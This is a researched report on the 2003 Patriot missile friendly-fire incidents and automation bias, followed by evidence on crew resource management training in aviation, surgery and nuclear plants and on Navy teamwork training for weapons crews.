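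The battalion's tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the computer fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion earlier in the war, adds details from Army sources. The second battery, Echo, saw a convincing missile symbol, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. Its crew could have opened a page of track data to check whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but two interceptors launched before anyone had read it. A few seconds later the screens showed the target destroyed, and the crews celebrated.

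The accounts disagree about whether the launch was intentional and what the system was tracking. According to the official summary, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, but Hawley says the director did not intend to fire. The summary also says the operators mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley believes that electromagnetic interference had produced a track where there was nothing, and that the interceptor, searching for a target with its own seeker, found the F/A-18 nearby. None of the battalion's data recorders were working, according to Riggs, so a full reconstruction is probably impossible. Hawley's account deserves more weight than a press summary because his team had read the inquiry documents, though it is still his interpretation of them.

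### Why the second look failed

Standby did not restore the step at which a person approves a particular shot. It blocked every shot, and the only way to unblock one was to unblock them all. The same spoken order therefore had different effects depending on a setting in another vehicle:

| Setting | Effect of making launchers ready | What a person must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Prepares them | Approve the track, or nothing is fired |
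| Automatic mode, launchers on standby | Fires at any track that meets the criteria | Stop the attack |
| Automatic mode with "Weapon Safe", added later | Prepares them | Consent to the track, or nothing is fired |

The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The order's wording added to the confusion, because "ready" sounds like a stage before firing. A battery officer could have exposed the misunderstanding in a couple of seconds by answering "We're in automatic, that will fire." But the battery crew also believed that a missile was about to hit them, and had little reason to question an order that would protect them.

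That belief rested on agreement between two batteries and a command post, which would have been strong evidence if their errors had been unrelated. Suppose a real missile always appears on both radars. If a false track on one radar is matched by a false track on the other only once in a hundred times, a second sighting multiplies the odds of a real missile by 100. If it is matched half the time, a second sighting only doubles the odds. The two radars were of the same type and worked in the same crowded airspace, and the command post relied on the batteries' reports, so the crews mistook a common-mode error for confirmation. Riggs describes hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, so the second sighting was probably much weaker evidence than it seemed.

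Human review could still prevent a mistaken launch when someone examined the evidence. About 100 miles to the south, the crew of Alpha Battery saw the symbol for the other F/A-18 change from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, but Riggs's sources say that the officers waited and studied the flight data, and the pilot survived. Alpha was further from the front and had more time. The next day, Echo's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the battalion. Its officers had authority to fire but held back because they no longer trusted the system. The sources are anonymous, but if they are right, Echo's crew rejected these false tracks the day after trusting one, without any new equipment or training.

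### How the Army got there

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how his branch had come to shoot down friendly aircraft. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people and watched crews train. Their work became known as the Patriot Vigilance project because Vane had complained that operators lacked vigilance.

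The team traced the accidents to Patriot's design. Engineers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without establishing whether people could do it reliably. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. At lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly, there is much more to confuse a computer. The Army originally told crews not to use the mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews faced Iraqi Scud missiles that flew too fast for operators to handle each step of an engagement.

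Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and neither operator training nor standing procedures included a warning about it. More warnings came just before the invasion. Riggs was in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait when soldiers saw what looked like an incoming missile. It was a Navy F/A-18, and an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" An internal Army report said that a battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's on-site trainer could not make the system reproduce false tracks for practice.

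Crews were therefore poorly prepared for the system's errors, and their organisation discouraged them from looking for them. After the apparent success against the Scuds, the Army's Patriot community prized "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Training consisted largely of rote drills, which crews could perform well without learning to judge an ambiguous track. The Army's own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard." Personnel managers also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at both the battery and the battalion, so the officer responsible for checking a novice's decisions could also be inexperienced.

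Three pieces of evidence support this diagnosis. Hawley described the dangers of relying on automation in air defence in a 1992 working paper, so his view was not based only on hindsight. The British board made the same criticism of training, although it had shared evidence with the American investigators. Crews also made similar errors in a later test of new Patriot software.

But the diagnosis is better at explaining why such accidents were likely than why these two happened. Alpha Battery's officers came from the same culture and training, and they held fire. The diagnosis also can't show how much each cause contributed, and Hawley says the team meant it as a broad explanation, not a reconstruction of what each operator did. Better judgment might have saved White, since the operators could have seen the track data by pressing a button. It would have helped the Tornado's crew less, because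 their transponder was broken and the Patriot crew that shot them down had no direct link to the battalion.

### Was Patriot in effect fully automated?

Hawley draws a stronger conclusion from his decades with Patriot. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew becomes a "de facto fully automated system" whatever its official mode, meaning the outcome is the same as if no crew were present.

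The uncertainty over which mode the crews were using gives this some support. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) say in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack. This contradicts Hawley's account of the F/A-18 but could be true of the Tornado, since the crew launched that missile, according to the British summary. If so, the Tornado crew approved the computer's mistake, the F/A-18 crew failed to stop one, and the choice of mode did not change the outcome for either aircraft.

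The nine successful engagements aren't evidence for or against Hawley's claim, because when the computer is right, a crew shoots down the missile whether or not it checks the computer's output. Only cases in which the computer is wrong can show whether crews check. Riggs's account includes some in which operators overruled the computer, so the claim is too strong if taken literally. But it fits crews who have little time and no particular reason to doubt the computer, as in both fatal cases.

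The 18% fratricide rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 11 engagements. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The rate depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 90 and Patriot crews had hit them all, the same two accidents would have made up about 2% of engagements. For a pilot, the risk per flight matters more. UPI reported more than 1,000 aircraft a day over Iraq, so there were probably over 10,000 flights before White's death, though many never came near a Patriot battery. Most friendly aircraft returned safely, partly because of the computer.

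Crews also had reasons to let the machine fire. Bertuccelli asks why they kept using automatic mode when they knew the radar showed false targets, and points out that a missed missile could kill thousands of people, whereas a mistaken shot would kill fewer than ten. If a missed missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot ten, a crew that only wants to minimise expected deaths should fire whenever the chance the missile is real exceeds about 1%. This argument is weaker for the Tornado, because an anti-radiation missile mainly endangers a radar and the soldiers near it. The argument also assumes that a crew must either fire at once or never. If the crew has ten seconds to read the target's speed, checking it before deciding may be better than either.

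Crews sometimes don't have those seconds. Hawley accepts that a crew facing a large salvo needs a high level of automation, and warns that operators who trust the machine too little can also fail. In May 2023, a Ukrainian Patriot unit faced 16 ballistic targets almost simultaneously from different directions, most of them aimed at the Patriot itself, as its brigade commander recalls in Babel's *The commander of the anti-aircraft brigade*. The crew could not have discussed each one. Hawley objects to using a mode designed for such attacks when a single doubtful track appears in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

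### The Army and the Navy

Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compare Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system to show how much depends on the organisation operating the system. The two systems offer almost the same manual and automatic modes for identifying tracks and firing.

The Army and Navy used these modes differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when an automatic mode is on. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment could be faulty and told crews to get as many air units as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. The Tornado's crew might have lived if the Patriot battery had been able to do this. But the manual also said if time was short, sailors had to assume a silent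 contact was an enemy, which is what the Patriot crew assumed.

Kahn and colleagues do not present the Navy's approach as safe. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending and took it for a fighter. They were under great stress and were fighting Iranian boats at the same time. Unlike the Patriot crews, who trusted their computers too much, the Vincennes crew would have done better to trust theirs more.

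The comparison shows that a weapon's technology does not determine how people supervise it. It can't show which service's approach is safer, because there have been few accidents and the two services have different crews and operate in different surroundings. The 1991 manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it may reflect what the Navy learned from the disaster rather than how the Vincennes crew had trained. The Navy's practices also did not prevent another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, from shooting down an American jet in 2024.

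### What changed, and what did not

The most drastic change came straight after White's death. The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless one of its controllers specifically authorised it. Hawley says ballistic missiles often leave too little time for this, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Its crews fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily they faced no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

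The Army also replaced the standby arrangement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents automatic fire until an operator explicitly consents to attack a track. This gives commanders the second look they wanted in 2003, regardless of the launchers' state.

The Army tried out a battalion-level Fire Coordination Center, similar in concept to the combat information center of an Aegis ship. The center could take over firing decisions from the small crews at the battery and battalion consoles. By trying it, the Army in effect conceded that two people in a van were no longer enough to make those decisions. Hawley's team watched a 2006 test of the center and the new software, in which mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, lost tracks and broken network links were still too frequent. The crews had not met their training goals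 before the test, so it is weak evidence of how well the center would work with a skilled team.

Instructors began to include situations like those of 2003 in training and to teach operators how to question the computer's classification. Hawley thought perhaps the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong. But in 2017 he wrote that courses were not substantially longer, that operators still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient, and that they still made the old mistakes in tests when events didn't follow the script. He also complained that nobody had clearly defined the "positive human control" that policy required of such weapons, and thought that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console.

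### Patriot crews in recent wars

Some of the same staffing patterns were visible in June 2025, when Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that roughly 44 American soldiers with two Patriot batteries had stayed to defend the base, and that the oldest was a 28-year-old captain. Fox News' *Joint Chiefs chair Dan Caine spotlights 44 heroes who defended US base* quotes him describing the tactical director, a lieutenant aged 25 or 26, as "the sole person responsible to defend this base." Caine meant it as praise, but Hawley had wanted more experience in that post and more support for the crew.

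CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) credits American and Qatari Patriot batteries with the successful defence and reports no casualties. Commanders had warning that morning, and Qatar had closed its airspace, so the crews were expecting missiles and there were few aircraft in the sky. That made identification much easier than over Iraq in 2003.

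Ukrainian crews have used Patriot far more intensively. One unit had destroyed nearly 250 targets by January 2026, more than 140 of them ballistic missiles, according to UNITED24 Media's *Just One American Patriot System*. The unit's commander said that three months of training had been more than enough for people who had worked with manual Soviet systems. This may support Hawley's call for longer training, though it seems to contradict it, because these operators already had experience of air defence with less automation.

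They also sometimes depart from the standard procedure. Ukrainska Pravda's *One missile per target* (2026) quotes a commander whose crew fires one interceptor at each target to save missiles, even where the rules provide for two to four. Crews are often shorter of time than of missiles. An operator interviewed in hromadske's *10 seconds to destroy a missile* said that against the fastest missiles he sometimes has "maybe one second to think", although newer early-detection tools have since added a few more seconds.

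These successes do not show how well crews protect friendly aircraft, because interception counts leave out false tracks that operators rejected and near misses that nobody reported. Fratricide also remains a risk. In March 2026, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Early rumours pointed to a ground-based missile system, but TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relays a report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot them down. In August 2024, Ukraine investigated whether one of its Patriot batteries had shot down a Ukrainian F-16, according to a headline in DefenseMirror's *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets in “Friendly Fire”*.

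## How do other high-stakes occupations train people to catch each other's errors, and does it work?

Airlines, hospitals and nuclear power plants all train people to catch each other's errors, largely with methods first used in the cockpit. Trainees usually like these courses and often work together better afterwards. It is harder to establish whether fewer people get hurt as a result. The best evidence comes from surgery and is encouraging but mixed.

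### The accidents behind airline training

In March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off run in fog on the island of Tenerife while a Pan Am 747 was still on the runway. The collision killed 583 people. According to *Safety behaviours* (2019), a training booklet from Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, the KLM first officer and flight engineer knew they had no take-off clearance but could not get their concerns across to the captain. The flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear of the runway, but dropped the matter when the captain said it was.

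The next year, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while they dealt with a landing-gear problem, and ran out of fuel. Ten people died. The first officer and flight engineer knew the fuel was running low but did not get the captain to understand how little time was left.

CASA traces such failures to the authority gradient, the difference in real or perceived power between crew members. Many airline captains of the time had been military pilots, some of them distinguished, and junior crew members were often afraid to question them. The gradient can also be too flat. When two pilots are equally skilled, one may be slow to point out the other's mistake for fear of causing offence.

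The US Air Force suggested teamwork training in 1951, after reviewing 7,518 accidents. Airlines took it up decades later, when jet engines and better instruments had made mechanical failures rare and most of the remaining accidents involved crew errors. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues also credit a 1979 simulator study that linked crew performance to the captain's style of leadership and communication.

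Crew resource management (CRM) trains airline crews to communicate, monitor each other and challenge a superior. Pilots disliked many of the early courses, which borrowed from business schools and assessed personality and leadership style. These courses aimed to change attitudes, but instructors could hardly measure attitudes or tell whether any change lasted once pilots returned to the cockpit. Over about two decades, airlines shifted the training's focus to behaviour that an examiner can observe, such as calling out a wrong altitude.

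### What airline crews practise

Before a flight, the captain briefs the crew on the plan and on likely threats, such as a storm or a colleague who is new to the aircraft. A captain who asks for corrections during the briefing is more likely to get them in flight. When conditions change, the crew pauses to brief again.

In flight, one pilot flies while the other monitors, comparing the instruments with the plan, calling out deviations and watching for signs that the flying pilot is overloaded. Many crews use a routine called "verbalize, verify, monitor". A pilot who wants to change the autopilot's mode first says so, the other pilot confirms that the change fits the plan, and both then watch whether the aircraft does what they expected.

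In this routine, as in a primed check between nurses, the second pilot knows what answer to expect, so it is better at catching slips than at catching mistaken beliefs that both pilots share. But the second pilot can check the announced action against a separate set of instruments before anyone carries it out.

Pilots also repeat clearances back to air traffic control so the controller can tell whether they understood. CRM courses teach that communication has not taken place until the receiver gives feedback. Without feedback, one pilot might hear an instruction to descend to 27,000 feet and the other might hear 26,000, and neither would notice.

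Earlier generations of pilots tended to hide mistakes because colleagues and employers expected near perfection. Instructors now teach crews that everyone will make errors and that the crew's job is to correct them before they endanger the aircraft. This makes it less embarrassing to admit a mistake or point one out.

Crews rehearse all of this in full-flight simulators. In line-oriented flight training, a complete crew flies a realistic trip from beginning to end while the instructor introduces problems, such as a sick passenger or a failing engine. The crew then discusses what it did well and badly. Airlines assess teamwork in these sessions alongside flying skill, so pilots cannot treat it as optional.

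Good crews also know when to reassign tasks. When geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 over New York in 2009, Captain Chesley Sullenberger took over the controls and the radio so that the first officer could try to restart the engines. The first officer had just finished training on the aircraft and knew the checklists better. All 155 people aboard survived the landing on the Hudson River.

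### How to challenge a captain

Speaking up once is often not enough. In January 2009, a cargo plane with a flap problem was approaching Lubbock, Texas, too slowly, and its stall warning went off several times. The first officer, who was flying, asked the captain whether she should break off the approach and try again. The captain said no and soon took the controls. The plane crashed short of the runway, seriously injuring the captain.

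The first officer had 2,109 flying hours and the captain, whom colleagues called a "guru", had 13,935. She told investigators that she had trusted him to have a good reason. She also said she should have asked again, but could not explain why she hadn't.

Many airlines teach a series of steps for this situation, each firmer than the last. The number and wording vary, but a common version has four steps known as PACE, for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The first officer at Lubbock might have used them like this:

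| Step | What she could have said or done |
|---|---|
| Probe | "We're slow and the stall warning is going off. Should we go around?" |
| Alert | "Captain, we're below approach speed with a flap fault. I'm worried we'll stall." |
| Challenge | "Captain, this approach is unsafe. We must go around now." |
| Emergency | Announce "Going around", apply full power and climb away |

She stopped after roughly the first step. A question is easy to dismiss because a busy captain can hear it as a request for information and simply answer it. The later steps are harder to misread that way. A shared script also protects the junior pilot, since a captain who has learned the same steps should recognise them as procedure rather than insolence.

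The steps take time, however. At 500 feet the plane was descending at 2,050 feet per minute, so it was about 15 seconds from the ground. A first officer who had waited until then would have had to skip to the last step and take the controls back from a "guru".

### Operating theatres

In surgical teams, as in cockpit crews, a senior person directs work that others can see going wrong. The US Veterans Health Administration, which runs a national network of hospitals, began a large programme based on CRM in 2006. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) reports that each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge each other over safety risks, to stop and reassess when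 something seemed wrong, and to brief before each operation and debrief after it. Trainers interviewed the team by telephone four times over the following year to coach it and check its progress.

The briefings gave staff a last chance to find problems before the first incision. Teams reported discovering that a patient was taking blood thinners or still needed clearance from a heart specialist. Debriefings mostly led to practical fixes, such as replacing broken instruments or ordering spare sets.

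A checklist is a cheaper way to start some of these conversations. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the World Health Organization's 19-item list in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*. The team reads it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Some items check for things the team may have forgotten, such as giving the patient antibiotics within the past hour or accounting for all the sponges. Others make people talk. Everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon says how much blood the patient may lose so that the anaesthetist can prepare.

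Healthcare has no common standard for CRM training, so two hospitals that both report having trained their staff in it may have taught them quite different things. Science Trends' *From aviation to healthcare* describes a review of 61 studies that looked at what the courses contained for this reason.

### Nuclear control rooms

Operators at nuclear power plants use a strict form of read-back called three-way communication. If a supervisor orders an operator to open valve 12, the operator repeats the order, and the supervisor confirms the repetition before the operator acts. This catches misheard words, but it doesn't reveal whether both people understand what the order will do. In 2003, for example, a Patriot officer could have correctly repeated "bring your launchers to ready" and the battery would still have fired.

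In peer checking, an operator points to a control and says what he or she is about to do, and a colleague confirms that the control and the action are correct. The colleague must do this before the operator acts, because closing a valve that was opened by mistake may not undo the consequences. Like the airline routine, peer checking works best against slips.

Nuclear control-room crews practise these habits together in simulators that copy their own control room. In the United States, they typically return to training every five or six weeks. Few other occupations can train like this, so nuclear crews are a promising group in which to look for benefits from team training. But published evaluations are scarce, and serious accidents are far too rare to use for comparing trained and untrained crews.

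### Submarines and carrier decks

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants. They called these high-reliability organisations, and later researchers added others, such as nuclear submarines. These organisations tend to treat small mistakes as warnings, train constantly and let the person who knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank.

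On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor may stop a landing if something is on the flight deck that shouldn't be there. In a much-repeated story from the USS Carl Vinson, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day the sailor received a public commendation. Such a reward teaches the whole crew that reporting a mistake is safe, a lesson they may not learn from a lecture on speaking up.

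This research describes habits well but provides only weak evidence that they prevent accidents. The researchers chose organisations partly for their good records and had no comparable group with bad ones. Equipment, money and strict selection of staff could explain some of the difference in records. Salas, Zajac and Marlow (2018), in *Transforming Health Care One Team at a Time*, count hospitals among high-reliability organisations because of their complexity, steep hierarchies and time pressure, although medical errors remain common. The term can therefore refer more to the danger of the work than to how safely people do it.

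A good organisation does not guarantee a good crew either. In 2001 the USS Greeneville, a US Navy submarine, surfaced beneath a Japanese fishing training vessel and sank it, killing nine people. The submarine was behind schedule, so its commanding officer rushed the crew through shortened preparations and began giving the steering orders himself without saying so. According to CASA, his manner and comments also discouraged the crew from correcting him.

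### What trainees liked, learned and did

Evaluators usually distinguish four levels of success: whether trainees liked the course, whether they learned anything, whether they behaved differently at work, and whether results such as safety improved. The evidence gets weaker with each successive level.

*Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) covered 28 evaluations of the training from aviation, medicine, offshore oil, shipping and nuclear power. Trainees generally liked the courses, but the effects on learning and behaviour were mixed within and between industries. The reviewers could not tell whether the training had made anyone safer. The psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a 2001 review.

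O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008) statistically combined 16 studies in *Crew resource management training effectiveness*. Participants rated the training four out of five on average. It had large effects on their attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on their knowledge. These averages are imprecise because there were so few studies, and O'Connor and colleagues urged researchers to publish the data needed to calculate effects.

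Studies with stronger designs also favour team training. In *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance*, McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues included only controlled experiments and found medium-sized benefits across 72 training programmes with 8,439 participants. This is good evidence that people can learn teamwork, though most teams in such experiments don't face emergencies like a stalling aircraft.

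The largest body of research comes from healthcare. *Saving Lives* (Hughes, Gregory and colleagues, 2016) found that training had benefits at all four levels, with effect sizes (d) from 0.37 to 0.89. These are the differences between the averages with and without training, measured in standard deviations, and they range from fairly small to large. The study covered 23,018 participants, according to Infection Control Today's *Team-Trained Healthcare Staff Can Reduce Patient Deaths by 15 Percent*.

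The 15% in that headline is easy to misread. Salas and colleagues give a similar figure from the same research, a 13% reduction in mortality, and explain that they converted it from an effect size. The conversion estimates the share of the comparison group that the average trained case would beat. That share is 50% if training has no effect and 63% if the effect size is about 0.33, and the 13-point difference is reported as a 13% "improvement". It doesn't mean that training would prevent 13 of every 100 deaths. The 15% was probably calculated in a similar way.

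Most of the underlying studies were also weak. Only 19 of the 146 evaluations (13%) measured both a trained and an untrained group before and after the training. In another review that Salas and colleagues cite, only 3% of the measures assessed patient outcomes.

Hughes and colleagues found a plausible sequence in which learning changed trainees' behaviour on the ward, and the changed behaviour improved results. Enjoying the course did not appear to lead to learning, so satisfaction surveys are a poor way for a hospital or an armed force to judge its training.

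### Did fewer patients die?

Three large studies in surgery counted deaths directly. In Ontario, Canada, nearly all hospitals adopted checklists between 2008 and 2010, shortly before and after the province told them to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months before each hospital's adoption with three months after it. Their results look quite different from those of the other two studies:

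| Study | Hospitals | Deaths per 1,000 operations, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neily and colleagues: team training | 74 | 17 | 14 |
| Same study: no training yet | 34 | 15 | 14 |
| Haynes and colleagues: checklist | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| Urbach and colleagues: checklist | 101 | 7.1 | 6.5 |

The death rates in Ontario were lower from the start, partly because about 60% of the patients went home the same day.

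Deaths fell by 18% in the veterans' hospitals that had the training and by 7% in those that did not, after adjustment for differences at the start. But the hospitals were not trained in random order, and those trained first had more deaths to begin with. Both groups ended at 14 deaths per 1,000, so some of the larger fall may be a return to normal after a bad year.

The net effect is also uncertain. Comparing the two declines suggests that training cut deaths by about 12%, but a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a range from 25% fewer deaths to 4% more, so chance alone could explain the difference. To address the imbalance, Neily and colleagues compared hospitals with similar starting points and found that the decline was about 50% greater with training, a statistically significant difference.

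Two further results suggest the training helped. Each additional quarter in the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations, and hospitals that held more briefings and debriefings saw larger declines. But the hospitals reported their own briefings, and well-run hospitals may both brief more and improve faster for other reasons. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011), a follow-up, found fewer complications too, but it used data from the same study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

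The first checklist trial had the most dramatic result but a weaker design. Haynes and colleagues followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after, in eight cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. Complications fell from 11% to 7%, and deaths nearly halved. The trial had no comparison group, so other changes in those months could have contributed. Staff also knew researchers were collecting data, which can make people more careful. In the four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

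Ontario is the better guide to what happens when a whole health system adopts a checklist. Across more than 215,000 operations, the fall in deaths was not statistically significant, and complications hardly changed. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. This rules out anything like the halving in the first trial, but is consistent with a useful effect, such as the 12% reduction estimated for the veterans' hospitals.

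One explanation for the disappointing result is that many teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations. Nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape thought this improbable, according to *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* in The Hospitalist. His doubt is reasonable, given that the nurses signed for double checks they had not done independently.

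Urbach and colleagues point out that only studies that included team training or a wider safety system had matched the first trial's success. But 97 of Ontario's 101 hospitals also had some special programme or education to introduce the checklist. These programmes may have been too short, since few hospitals are likely to have closed their operating rooms for a day and coached staff for a year. Three months may also have been too early to see a benefit that grows with practice. On balance, the evidence favours sustained training over a checklist alone, but no study here randomly assigned hospitals to one or the other.

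### Why airlines can't measure it the same way

It is easier to test whether training prevents deaths in surgery than whether it prevents airline accidents, because deaths in surgery are far more common. Suppose that 15 in every 1,000 surgical patients die, and that training prevents 30% of these deaths. A study would need about 10,000 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If airlines have one accident per million flights and training prevents 30% of those, a study would need about 148 million flights in each group to have the same chance. The world's airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year, so researchers would have to follow all of them for more than seven years, with half the crews untrained.

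Crew resource management (CRM) training is now compulsory for commercial crews, and no regulator would allow a trial that left some crews untrained, so there is no untrained group to compare them with. Flying has become safer. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority notes that commercial flight hours doubled over 20 years while deaths halved, so the death rate per hour fell by about three-quarters. But aircraft, navigation and warning systems improved in the same period, and nobody can say how much of the gain came from crews.

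Individual accidents are hard to interpret. In 1989, an engine failure on United Airlines Flight 232 destroyed all the hydraulics that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. The crew worked out how to steer anyway, and 184 of the 296 people aboard survived the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. Captain Al Haynes gave crew resource management (CRM) training much of the credit. He may well have been right, but no crew without that training attempted the same landing, so we can't tell how much it helped.

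Researchers therefore measure behaviour in simulators instead, where they can stage the same emergency for many crews and count how often someone speaks up or catches a planted error. This is a much better measure than trainee satisfaction, but researchers still have to assume that crews who do well in the simulator also have fewer accidents.

### Automation as a crew member

Shively and colleagues, who work mainly at NASA's Ames Research Center, propose extending crew resource management (CRM) to software. Because software can now suggest actions and monitor its operators, they argue that designers should build it to behave like a good colleague and that crews should train with it as they would with a colleague.

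The proposal starts with two-way communication between the pilot and the software. The software would give its reasons and its degree of confidence, and the pilot could tell it things its sensors can't detect. If a passenger fell ill, for example, the software might propose the nearest airport, and the pilot could reply that another one has a better hospital nearby. The software would then compare the two options. Most automation at the time could neither explain its suggestions nor evaluate the pilot's.

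The crew and the software would also have "working agreements", which set out in advance who does what and under which conditions. The software might follow a route by itself but request confirmation if it detected a hazard. It could also have instructions to warn the crew when their plan has become dangerous, and to take control in extreme cases, such as when the pilot is unconscious.

A working agreement might have helped the Patriot crews of 2003 by stating what the computer would do when a launcher became ready. A computer that showed the reasons for its classifications could also have displayed the track's speed next to the word "missile".

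Shively and colleagues partly acknowledge the proposal's weaknesses. A captain's rank does not stop software from issuing a warning, but the captain may still ignore it, and they say more research is needed on how to make people listen. For weapons, overtrust seems at least as serious a problem, because presenting the machine as a trusted teammate could strengthen automation bias. A human colleague can check a radar reading by looking out of the window or phoning another unit, but a computer whose only source is that radar has no way to check it and will produce a fluent explanation even when its reading is wrong. The paper sets out a concept without testing any of this on crews.

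### When the training has a chance

Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants differ in how well their working conditions support training people to catch each other's errors. Nuclear operators often work with the same colleagues for long periods and learn each other's habits. Airline pilots may meet for the first time an hour before take-off, but they can still work together because they have all learned the same roles, phrases and procedures. Surgical teams also change often, but their work is less standardised. Having everyone say their name before an operation helps a little.

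Practice has to continue after the course, as it does for pilots and nuclear operators. The benefits at the veterans' hospitals were larger the longer the hospitals stayed in the programme. Much less evidence supports a one-day course on speaking up with no follow-up.

People also need to find out soon whether they were right. A pilot who misses a wrong autopilot setting usually sees the aircraft drift off course within a minute or two, and a simulator session ends with a debriefing while everyone remembers what happened. Missile crews, by contrast, rarely get feedback on a misidentified aircraft except in exercises. However, Hughes and colleagues found that healthcare programmes with feedback did less well than those without. Clumsy feedback or other differences between the programmes could explain this, but the result is a reason to test how instructors give feedback before assuming it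 helps.

Finally, objecting is much easier when the crew has a safe alternative, because a junior person who turns out to be wrong has caused only a delay. A pilot with doubts about a landing can go around, which takes some fuel and a few minutes. A surgical team can usually pause before the first incision, and reactor operators can shut the reactor down.

Even when a safe option is available, people must feel free to use it. In 2003, the driver of a train south of Sydney had a heart attack at the controls. The guard could have applied the emergency brake but didn't, and the train left the track at high speed, killing the driver and six passengers. Investigators found that guards were reluctant to question drivers and that neither group had received any teamwork training.

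A pause can also become dangerous if it lasts too long. The crew of United 173 sensibly circled near Portland to gain time, but they kept circling until the plane ran out of fuel. For an air-defence crew facing a real missile, waiting may become dangerous within seconds.

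## What happened when weapons crews were trained in teamwork?

US Navy crews that practised teamwork in simulators coordinated better, and observers rated their performance higher. The Army had more trouble changing how it trained Patriot crews. Neither the Navy's experiments nor the Army's studies link such training to fewer wrongful engagements, in which a crew fires at a friendly or civilian target.

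### The Navy's stress programme

After USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Office of Naval Research began a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* (McCarthy, Johnston and Paris) also traces the programme to USS Stark, a frigate that an Iraqi jet hit with missiles in 1987. The Stark's crew had failed to stop a real attacker, so simply making crews quicker or slower to shoot would have solved one ship's problem and worsened the other's.

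Researchers tested much of the training on networked computers that imitated the air-defence consoles of an Aegis ship. The scenarios were set in the Persian Gulf, with possible attackers hidden among neutral and friendly aircraft.

One product was stress exposure training, in which students first learn how stress affects the body, attention and teamwork. They then learn to relax tense muscles, to stop worrying about their own anxiety, and to keep talking to colleagues. Finally, they use these techniques in combat scenarios that gradually add time pressure, workload and ambiguity.

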